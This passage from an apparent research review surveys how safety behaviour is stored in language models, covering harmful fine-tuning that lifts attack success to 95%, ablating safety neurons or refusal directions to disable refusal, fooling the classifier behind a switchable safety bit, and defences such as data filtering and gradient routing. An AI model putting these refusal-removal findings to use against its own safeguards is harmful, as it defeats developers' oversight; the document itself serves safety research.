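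Repairing a model's safety behavior can take very little data and computing time. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful examples, which raised attack success from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, and attack success fell to zero. The same repair reduced attack success from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral 7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, slightly below each model's rate before the harmful fine-tuning. On Llama 2, the repair took a minute or two of computing time and left general abilities almost unchanged.

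Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at how the weights would have to change to make the model refuse again. Most of that change lies along a few directions, nearly opposite to the changes that harmful fine-tuning makes, so a small change along them can cancel the damage. The same structure may also make the damage easy to cause. The repair worked on ordinary chat models, so it supports the case for concentrated safety but doesn't show that a model needs an explicit switch.

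### Safety as a choice carried by few units

Ordinary safety training may already produce something close to a single decision. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, note that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning. Safety training only has to teach it to choose between answering and refusing, and to refuse in a few standard ways. The choice is a simple yes-or-no classification, so they predict that a small number of neurons can perform it.

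*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) supports the idea that the choice to refuse is shallow. Disabling the attention heads most important for reasoning cut accuracy on a reasoning task to near chance, but refusal did not depend on those heads. The paper treats this as a weakness, since a model that refuses without reasoning may be relying on superficial cues.

To find the units that carry safety, Li and Kim scored each neuron or channel on two sets of data, one about safety and one about general tasks:

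importance = variance of the unit's activation × squared size of the weights leading out of it

A unit is safety-critical if it scores much higher on the safety set than on the utility set, and utility-critical if the reverse is true. Complex units matter for both safety and utility, while redundant units matter for neither. "Redundant" here means unneeded, whereas redundant pathways to refusal are working backups.

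They then removed each group except the complex units, which make up about 85% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives percentages for that model.

| Units removed | Share of all units | Accuracy on general tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.2 | 15.5 |
| Safety-critical | 1.4 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Utility-critical | 6.8 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| Redundant | 6.6 | 60.8 | 12.5 |

Removing 1.4% of the units disabled most refusals, so refusal in this model is bottlenecked. It still depends on other units, the complex ones, which supply the general knowledge that both safety and ordinary tasks require.

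If a model's safety depends on a few units, protecting them might keep it safe while it learns new tasks. Li and Kim found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, turned more than half of its safety-critical units into complex ones. They then fine-tuned two models on Dolly and on Alpaca, a similar set, with selected units frozen so that training could not change them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

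| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and top 6% of complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing helped in every case without reducing performance on general tasks, but it never fully preserved safety. The best results also required freezing far more than the safety-critical units. In Llama 2, the safety-critical and complex units together make up about 72% of the total, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can keep a model safe by freezing only the 1.3% of units that are safety-critical.

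Li and Kim argue that which units are frozen matters more than how much is frozen, because three methods that train only a few weights damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. The comparison doesn't establish this, since such methods can add new weights that change the model's behavior while the old ones stay fixed. Alpaca and Dolly are also harmless datasets, and freezing has failed against deliberately harmful fine-tuning, as "Is trained safety concentrated, and is that why it breaks?" discusses.

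The spare units may offer another way to keep safety separate. Training a model to behave as its developers intend, called alignment, often reduces some of the model's abilities, perhaps because it changes units that were doing other work. Li and Kim propose using the spare units as an "alignment budget". They trained only the least important 20% of the original Llama-7B to follow instructions. Its score on school mathematics rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 8.8%. But training all the weights gave a higher score on a broad knowledge test, 37.8% compared with 33.7%. The experiment covered general instruction-following, so it doesn't show whether spare units could hold refusal, or whether refusal would be harder to remove from them.

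### Setting a model's goal directly

A more ambitious version of the argument applies to a model's goals. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that an advanced AI system will contain a general-purpose search process that looks for plans to achieve whatever goal it is given. It also assumes that the system will have an internal concept of something developers would want as its goal, such as what the user intends. Developers would locate both and make that concept the goal of the search.

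This method would solve the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its developers were training it to pursue. The developers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the systems that matter will work this way. He argued that searching through plans is slow, so training should favor shortcuts, and shortcuts built for one goal may not serve another. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, whose rules for spotting winning moves would be little use if its goal became having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in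 a maze whatever the destination.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attempt on a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to a location the researchers had chosen. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely the network was to head straight there, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. This redundancy limited the researchers' control, much as redundant refusal limits an attacker's.

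Retargeting remains a proposal for language models. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth still names it as the final step of a research program, but thinks it can't be carried out yet because the theory of how minds form abstract concepts is too incomplete.

### Who else can use the switch

The main objection to all these designs is that anyone who holds the weights can also use the developer's switch. Feng and colleagues criticize safety methods based on the refusal direction because adversaries can remove it, but their own table shows a similar weakness. With the safety bit set to 1, refusal of harmful prompts drops from 99.5% to 39%. An attacker has to search for a refusal direction but already knows where an explicit bit is.

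They reply that setting the bit requires access to the model's internals, and that a company deploying such a model would need to control that access. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes one way to do this. The model learns three modes of response, and a secret code in its instructions selects among them. The company's server adds the code where users cannot see it, and can switch the model to refusal when a filter marks a prompt as high-risk.

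Keeping the bit on a server stops customers from setting it directly, but a prompt can still mislead the classifier that sets it. In the worst case Feng and colleagues report, attacks that added text to the end of harmful questions succeeded 18.6 to 20.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the comparison model without the bit. If the classifier wrongly sets the bit to 1, the rest of the model still refuses some harmful prompts, but fewer than half.

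The reply is weaker when customers can fine-tune the model. They never see the switch, but their data can change how the rest of the network responds to it. The company can still freeze the switch and repair the customized model before deploying it, which is when easy repair is most valuable.

The reply no longer works once the weights are public or stolen, because the developer cannot hide the switch, check its readings or repair the copy. Adding the switch to a model that already refuses reliably is a partial remedy. The Safe Transformer with its bit set to 1 refused about as many harmful prompts as the original model, which suggests that the original refusal mechanism survived beside the new one. A stronger original mechanism would leave an attacker with more to disable. But the single control would then be less convenient, since setting the bit to 1 would not correct mistaken refusals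 by the original mechanism.

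## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities out or in removable parts

Redundant pathways and explicit switches both control whether a model uses its knowledge. Other researchers would rather limit the knowledge itself. If a model never learned how to cause serious harm, or if its developer has deleted the weights that held that knowledge, an attacker gains little by disabling refusal.

An attacker can suppress a model's refusal with a single edit to its activations, but needs good data and computing power to teach it a missing subject. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute said in a University of Oxford announcement that a model trained without the unwanted knowledge "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people tried to train it further.

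### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from ordinary data, and the others from data without text about dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. Another language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the training data, and more than 90% of documents pass at this point.
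2. A classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges dangerous. It is a small language model that learned the distinction from about 198,000 labeled examples.

Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weaker one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword list flagged, which was about 8% of the main training data. The weaker filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

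The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but aren't dangerous themselves. On a version that doesn't show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model on four tests of general knowledge and language.

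The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The tests also included circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes a chosen topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not chosen for its biology content, quickly undid circuit breaking. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

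Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP tests and training texts cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. No one yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

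### When the attacker supplies the facts

A model can use a fact it doesn't remember if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt.

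Filtered models that were also trained with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two defenses complement each other because filtering keeps facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's use of facts from elsewhere. The combination also withstood the other attacks better than either defense alone. But no model in the study resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and put the abstract in the prompt.

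O'Brien, the study's first author, now takes this weakness more seriously. In a post written in the fall, O'Brien (2026) calls data filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that the paper was too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien reasoned that a person with a search tool could use the facts directly, so a model would add little. That argument looks weaker now that models work as agents. O'Brien already knows how to code, yet reports "tremendous uplift" from a group of AI agents running experiments around the clock.

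A commenter on O'Brien's first announcement of the study raised a related objection, that a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry. The commenter granted that language models had been poor at this up to then, but argued that a developer could prevent it only by damaging the model's general abilities, since the model would be using the same reasoning that makes it useful for everything else. Tests on models with 6.9 billion weights can't settle the matter, because the objection is about models that reason much better.

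Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning either. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove those documents. A tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. Filtering may therefore limit what an unsafe model can do without making it more likely to refuse.

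### The labeling problem

Inaccurate labels limit how well a filter works. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of dangerous documents (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous (precision).

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 dangerous documents. At these rates the classifier catches 980 of them and misses 20, but it also flags about 1,250 harmless ones. If the developer makes it less sensitive, it will flag fewer harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones.

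The 20 missed documents may matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on poisoned training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If the same is true of dangerous documents that slip past a filter, a developer with a larger dataset needs a more accurate classifier to get the same protection.

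Some material is also hard to label because the same skill can be used for good or harm. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. The company removed data related to cyberattack and defense from training but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, which was higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures.

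O'Brien calls this result "pretty weak". Either the filter missed a lot of relevant data, or the model could build most of the skill from ordinary programming, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Better labels would help only in the first case. Virology may be easier to separate, since fewer everyday tasks depend on it.

### Gradient routing

Another approach keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. The developer can then delete those weights.

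In ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and an algorithm works backward from the errors to calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient shows how a small change in that weight would change the error, and training adjusts every weight accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest case:

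change to a weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. With a mask of 1, the text adjusts the weight as usual, and with a mask of 0 it leaves the weight unchanged. The mask gives developers the control that, according to premise 4 of the argument that the two aims conflict, ordinary training lacks.

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove a subject from a model with 28 million weights, which they trained on children's stories. The subject was forests, and about a fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They worked in three steps:

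1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, but reduce or even reverse the original neurons' learning on selected words in the forest stories, so that the new neurons do most of it.
3. Delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on other stories to repair the damage.

Data filtering was the most robust to retraining when every forest story had a label. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering, even after the researchers retrained both models on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

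Deleting a capability can also damage the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues tested this with virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" and routed the learning from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by 1.69 on virology papers and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text.

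They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above on web text. So some of the removal was specific to virology, though two documents are a very mild attack.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a cleaner version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few weights in every layer for the subject they want to remove, and treat three kinds of training text differently.

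| Training text | Removable weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | On | Removable weights only |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | On | All weights |

Switching off the removable weights for safe text trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero, and the model should perform much as before.

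Cloud and colleagues masked gradients as they passed backward between layers, which disturbed learning in the weights of earlier layers. Selective gradient masking instead lets the gradients through, then cancels the updates to weights that should not learn.

In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, as labeled by Wikipedia's own classifier. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

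They measured each model's losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less computation. A high penalty is good on biology and bad on everything else. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the ordinary model's level on biology.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
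|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

A standard unlearning method, applied to the ordinary model after training, lasted only 13 million tokens. "Can a dangerous capability be cut out after the model has learned it?" covers these methods.

Selective gradient masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of the related sciences. However, it slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of losing 5 or 6% of the computation. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they used the training time saved on biology for other subjects.

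The figure of 92 million tokens slightly overstates the method's resistance to relearning. Its model was a little worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, and a weaker model may relearn anything more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at about the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, it took about as long to relearn the biology as the model trained with the weak filter. It relearned faster at first, which suggests that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

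In principle, one training run could produce both a full model for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else. But this model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%. A developer therefore has to accept somewhat less thorough removal to get a useful full model.

### A core with one module per domain

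Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model around this use. A vaccine researcher may need virology while other users don't, and training a separate filtered model for every group would be very expensive. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer a large core and one small module for each sensitive domain:

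layer output = core + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. A mixture of experts also has many sub-networks in a layer, but a router learns to pick a few of them for each piece of text. GRAM has no router; the labels determine which modules run in training, and the developer chooses which run afterward.

When the model trains on general text, the core learns. Occasionally, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core can work with or without one. When the model trains on a topic such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main test).

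Letting the core learn from sensitive text is a deliberate compromise. In a small model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often it happened. Their yardstick is the compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ steps in the ordinary model's full training run

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. When the core never learned from the sensitive stories, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89, so the model did better on general stories but also kept more of its ability on the topics meant to be removed.

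The ratio for a removed domain stays above zero even with perfect filtering, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remains.

The table lists compute ratios from the main test on stories, which used a model with 26 million weights and four removable topics. "Adapters" are small sets of extra weights, one per topic, added by fine-tuning a model trained only on general stories.

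| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Standard unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, using one training run instead of five. Unlearning looked tolerable until the researchers retrained the model and nearly all the unlearned capabilities came back.

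A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights and 16 billion tokens of general text from web pages, code and scientific papers. It also used about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text and on both the kept and removed domains. GRAM's removal of domains also survived retraining much better than standard unlearning did.

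Adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test, so the results don't show that a developer needs to route gradients from the start. But when Roland and colleagues switched on several domains together, the model with adapters got worse at virology, while the GRAM model stayed equally good with all four modules on. Four modules that work in any combination give a developer 16 versions of the model from one training run.

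### Does the separation hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training data for larger models. Both filtering and GRAM worked better at larger sizes. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed domains fell, while the ratios on general text and on virology, the domain they kept, stayed high.

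Small models may mostly learn general features of language, which a model trained on filtered data can still pick up from the remaining text. Larger models may learn more domain-specific knowledge, which they can't pick up if the text containing it has been filtered out.

The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once, which makes those results less certain. GRAM's virology score also jumped above the trend at 5 billion weights. They attribute the jump to a change in how they combined gradients during training.

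The test's design also partly explains why larger models appeared more resistant to relearning. At every model size, the simulated attacker had about 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain. That was about a fifth of the domain's original training text for the smallest model, but about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might have recovered more.

### Half the labels missing

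In the tests above, GRAM had a label for every document. Real training data doesn't come fully labeled, so Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million weights after removing half of the labels.

Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabeled text as general text, so the shared weights learned from any virology in it. GRAM ran the core and all four modules on unlabeled text and updated them all. The table gives compute ratios with every sensitive domain removed.

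| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | not given | 0.85 |

The strongest evidence for removable parts over filtering comes from tests with incomplete labels. GRAM is at best a cheaper imitation of filtering when the labels are complete, but when half are missing it removes far more of the dangerous capability than filtering does, with a small loss in general ability. To get this result, the researchers had to make the modules about an eighth of their usual size and the core slightly smaller.

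### Absorption

It is odd that this works at all. Nothing forces unlabeled virology into the virology module, because every weight is free to learn from it. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they call absorption:

1. Labeled text trains the module to compute features that are useful for the whole domain.
2. The module also runs on unlabeled text from that domain, where those features help to predict the next word.
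3. The prediction errors are then smaller, so the other weights have less reason to learn the same features.

If the module has learned from labeled papers how viruses enter cells, it already predicts much of an unlabeled paper on the subject. That leaves little error to drive learning in the core, and what the model does learn tends to build on features in the module.

Two results fit this account. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the learning for the word "California" to one number in its activations. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. An earlier modular design failed to remove a subject when some labels were missing. It runs only one module per layer at a time, so the module for a subject takes no part in predicting unlabeled text about that subject.

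Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled text leaks into the rest of the model. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. In one run, the training data for a model with 64 million weights included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With their method, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, the opposite of what the poisoning research suggests for filtering.

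Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients directly. Unlabeled Spanish changed the removable weights much more than unlabeled English did, as absorption predicts. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, which is harder to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues likewise treat absorption as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing, so it is safer to rely on the measured leakage than on absorption as the explanation for it.

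### What removable parts have yet to show

Dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap, which limits every method here. Much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon, for example, is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of skills than a filter can, but they accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that share its foundations. Roland and colleagues say clean separation may be impossible when the overlap is large. The domains they chose weren't a very hard test of this, since a general assistant can do without most virology papers but not without programming.

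The attacks on GRAM were also small, using half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that more data would partly restore the removed capabilities, as happens with filtering. The attack on selective gradient masking was longer, but the model had only 254 million weights.

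Dangerous facts supplied in the prompt also remain a problem. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to them as data filtering is, and they see the method as one of several layers of defense.

The protection from removable modules also depends on who can access the complete model. A developer can delete the sensitive modules before releasing open weights, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject again. But a developer who keeps the modules for trusted customers still has a complete model, and a thief who copied it would get the dangerous capabilities too.

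The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the trends continue at that scale. Like Shilov and colleagues, they judged removal by how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it could help someone do harm. They also warn that using GRAM in production would take considerable engineering work.

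None of these studies tested what happens when a developer turns such a model into a chat assistant. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules. Models normally learn to refuse during that later training, so these experiments don't show where a modular model would store refusal.

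## Is trained safety concentrated, and is that why it breaks?

Most chat models learn to refuse late in training. A common explanation for why their safeguards break so easily is that this late training puts refusal in one small part of the network. The explanation combines two claims, that safety is concentrated and that the concentration makes it fragile. Even if safety is concentrated, it might break for some other reason.

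### Removing 3% of the weights

The early evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who looked for weights that matter for safety and for little else. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights and two sets of examples. One set paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They scored every weight on each set:

importance = average of |weight × gradient|

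The product estimates how much the model's error would change if that weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues took the weights that scored highest for safety, excluding those that also scored high for usefulness.

The subtraction matters because a model uses many of the same weights to understand harmful requests and ordinary ones. When the researchers removed the top safety weights without subtracting anything, the smaller model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%. When they left the shared weights in place, removing less than 3% of all weights raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

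They found a similar result with ranks, the simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix. Each matrix in the smaller model has up to 4,096 ranks, and removing fewer than 100 from each (about 2.5%) disabled most refusals. In one such test, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and its general accuracy did not change.

Refusal in Llama 2 therefore depends on a small set of weights. But Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, so some of the attacks they counted may not have made the model help with the request.

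Liu, Li and Wu (2026) show in *Perturbation Probing* that a model can lose many of its stock refusals and still rarely give harmful content. They looked for neurons in Qwen3-4B that push the first word of an answer toward a refusal, such as "Sorry", and away from agreement, such as "Sure". Switching off the top 50, or 0.014% of the neurons they examined, changed the form of 80% of the model's responses to 520 harmful requests. In 57% of all the responses, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses gave harmful content, each with a disclaimer.

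A smaller test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. With 50 neurons turned off, the model complied with 12 of 14 requests it had previously refused, though the researchers generated only the first 60 tokens of each answer. The larger test is better evidence, and it suggests that these neurons control how a refusal is worded more than whether the model withholds help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly warns that finding parts that carry refusal in some models does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

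### Do different searches find the same region?

If safety occupied a definite region of the weights, searches that start from different harmful requests should find roughly the same region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods. The methods look for individual weights, neurons, whole layers, and weights in the small add-on matrices that some kinds of fine-tuning use. The researchers ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured how far the ten resulting regions overlapped, using intersection over union (IoU):

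IoU = number of parts in all ten regions ÷ number of parts in at least one region

An IoU of 1 means the ten regions are identical, and 0 means no part belongs to all ten. Li and colleagues then excluded the parts that also mattered for ordinary instructions and measured the overlap again. The method for individual weights comes from Wei and colleagues. One version scores a weight by its effect on the model's error, and the other by its effect on a layer's output. The table gives the range across models.

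| What the method looks for | IoU | IoU without useful parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, scored by effect on error | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, scored by effect on output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Add-on weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The 0.01 figure comes from one Mistral model, and the other two models tested with that method scored 0.39 and 0.45. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the layer method's results.

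They suggest that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods cannot find it reliably. But the regions overlap far more than they would by chance. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the ten regions had an IoU of 0.29 when each covered 1% of the weights, whereas ten random selections of that size would have almost nothing in common. The measure is also strict, because it counts a part as shared only if all ten regions include it.

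The choice of harmful requests explains some of the disagreement. Nine of the ten sets of requests came from the same source. In a test on Llama 3, the overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last set added was the ninth from that source, but by 23.7% when it was the set from a different source. When each set covered a single kind of harm, the weight-scoring method produced similar regions for similar topics (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). So some of the weights in a supposed safety region may be weights the model uses for a topic such as drugs or cybercrime.

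Other searches have given more consistent results. *NeST* (2026) reports an average overlap of 76.8% between the safety neurons found with different random seeds, and largely the same neurons with different harmful prompts. Its method picks neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so it may be finding general detectors of harm. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five repetitions of the safety training itself with different seeds. That test did not vary the harmful requests, which were the main source of disagreement for Li and colleagues.

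There may also be several small regions that can each produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked neurons in two ways, and the top groups overlapped by only 3 to 6%, yet editing either group was enough to install refusal. Two searches can therefore find different neurons without either being wrong. But this experiment added refusal rather than removing it, so it does not show that a model that already refuses would keep refusing after losing one of the groups.

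How concentrated refusal looks also depends on the size of the parts being counted. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts larger components and finds that a model needs 28 to 48% of them to reproduce most of the effect of pushing its activations toward refusal, which is too many to call one small part. In two of the four models, the remaining components could still produce 18% and 35% of the effect.

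### One direction, several, or one signal repeated

Concentration is clearest in the activations, where erasing a single direction stops most refusals. But there is more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a search for whole cones of them:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

The directions b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. The search looks for a set in which every combination r triggers refusal when added and prevents it when erased. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

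Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers erased one, activity along another also fell in later layers, because those layers compute their output from everything that earlier layers pass on. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one leaves the other's share of the activations unchanged at every layer.

Several directions met this standard, though the later ones had less effect on refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these independent directions at once disabled more refusals, and erasing four had a larger effect than erasing the usual refusal direction. But erasing several refusal directions computed in different layers worked no better than erasing one, probably because they are versions of one signal that the model repeats from layer to layer. This repetition could protect refusal if a single layer is damaged, but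 not if an attacker erases the signal at every layer.

A model can have several refusal directions without refusal being redundant. The search for a cone selects for directions whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests, so the directions in a cone are not backups for one another.

The independent directions are a mixed case. In one model, erasing the first one let around 36% of attacks succeed, so most refusals survived. We would expect this if the model adds up several signals and refuses when the total is high enough. Losing one signal would then make it comply with borderline requests, and losing several would make it comply with most harmful requests.

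Variety in refusal directions is easy to mistake for redundancy. Joad and colleagues' new figures come from testing three models on a shared pool of harmful prompts. Erasing a single direction, computed from a mixture of 11 kinds of prompt, removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. Erasing the 11 separate refusal directions one at a time removed less than 20% of refusals in 26 of the 33 cases, which on its own would make refusal look widely spread.

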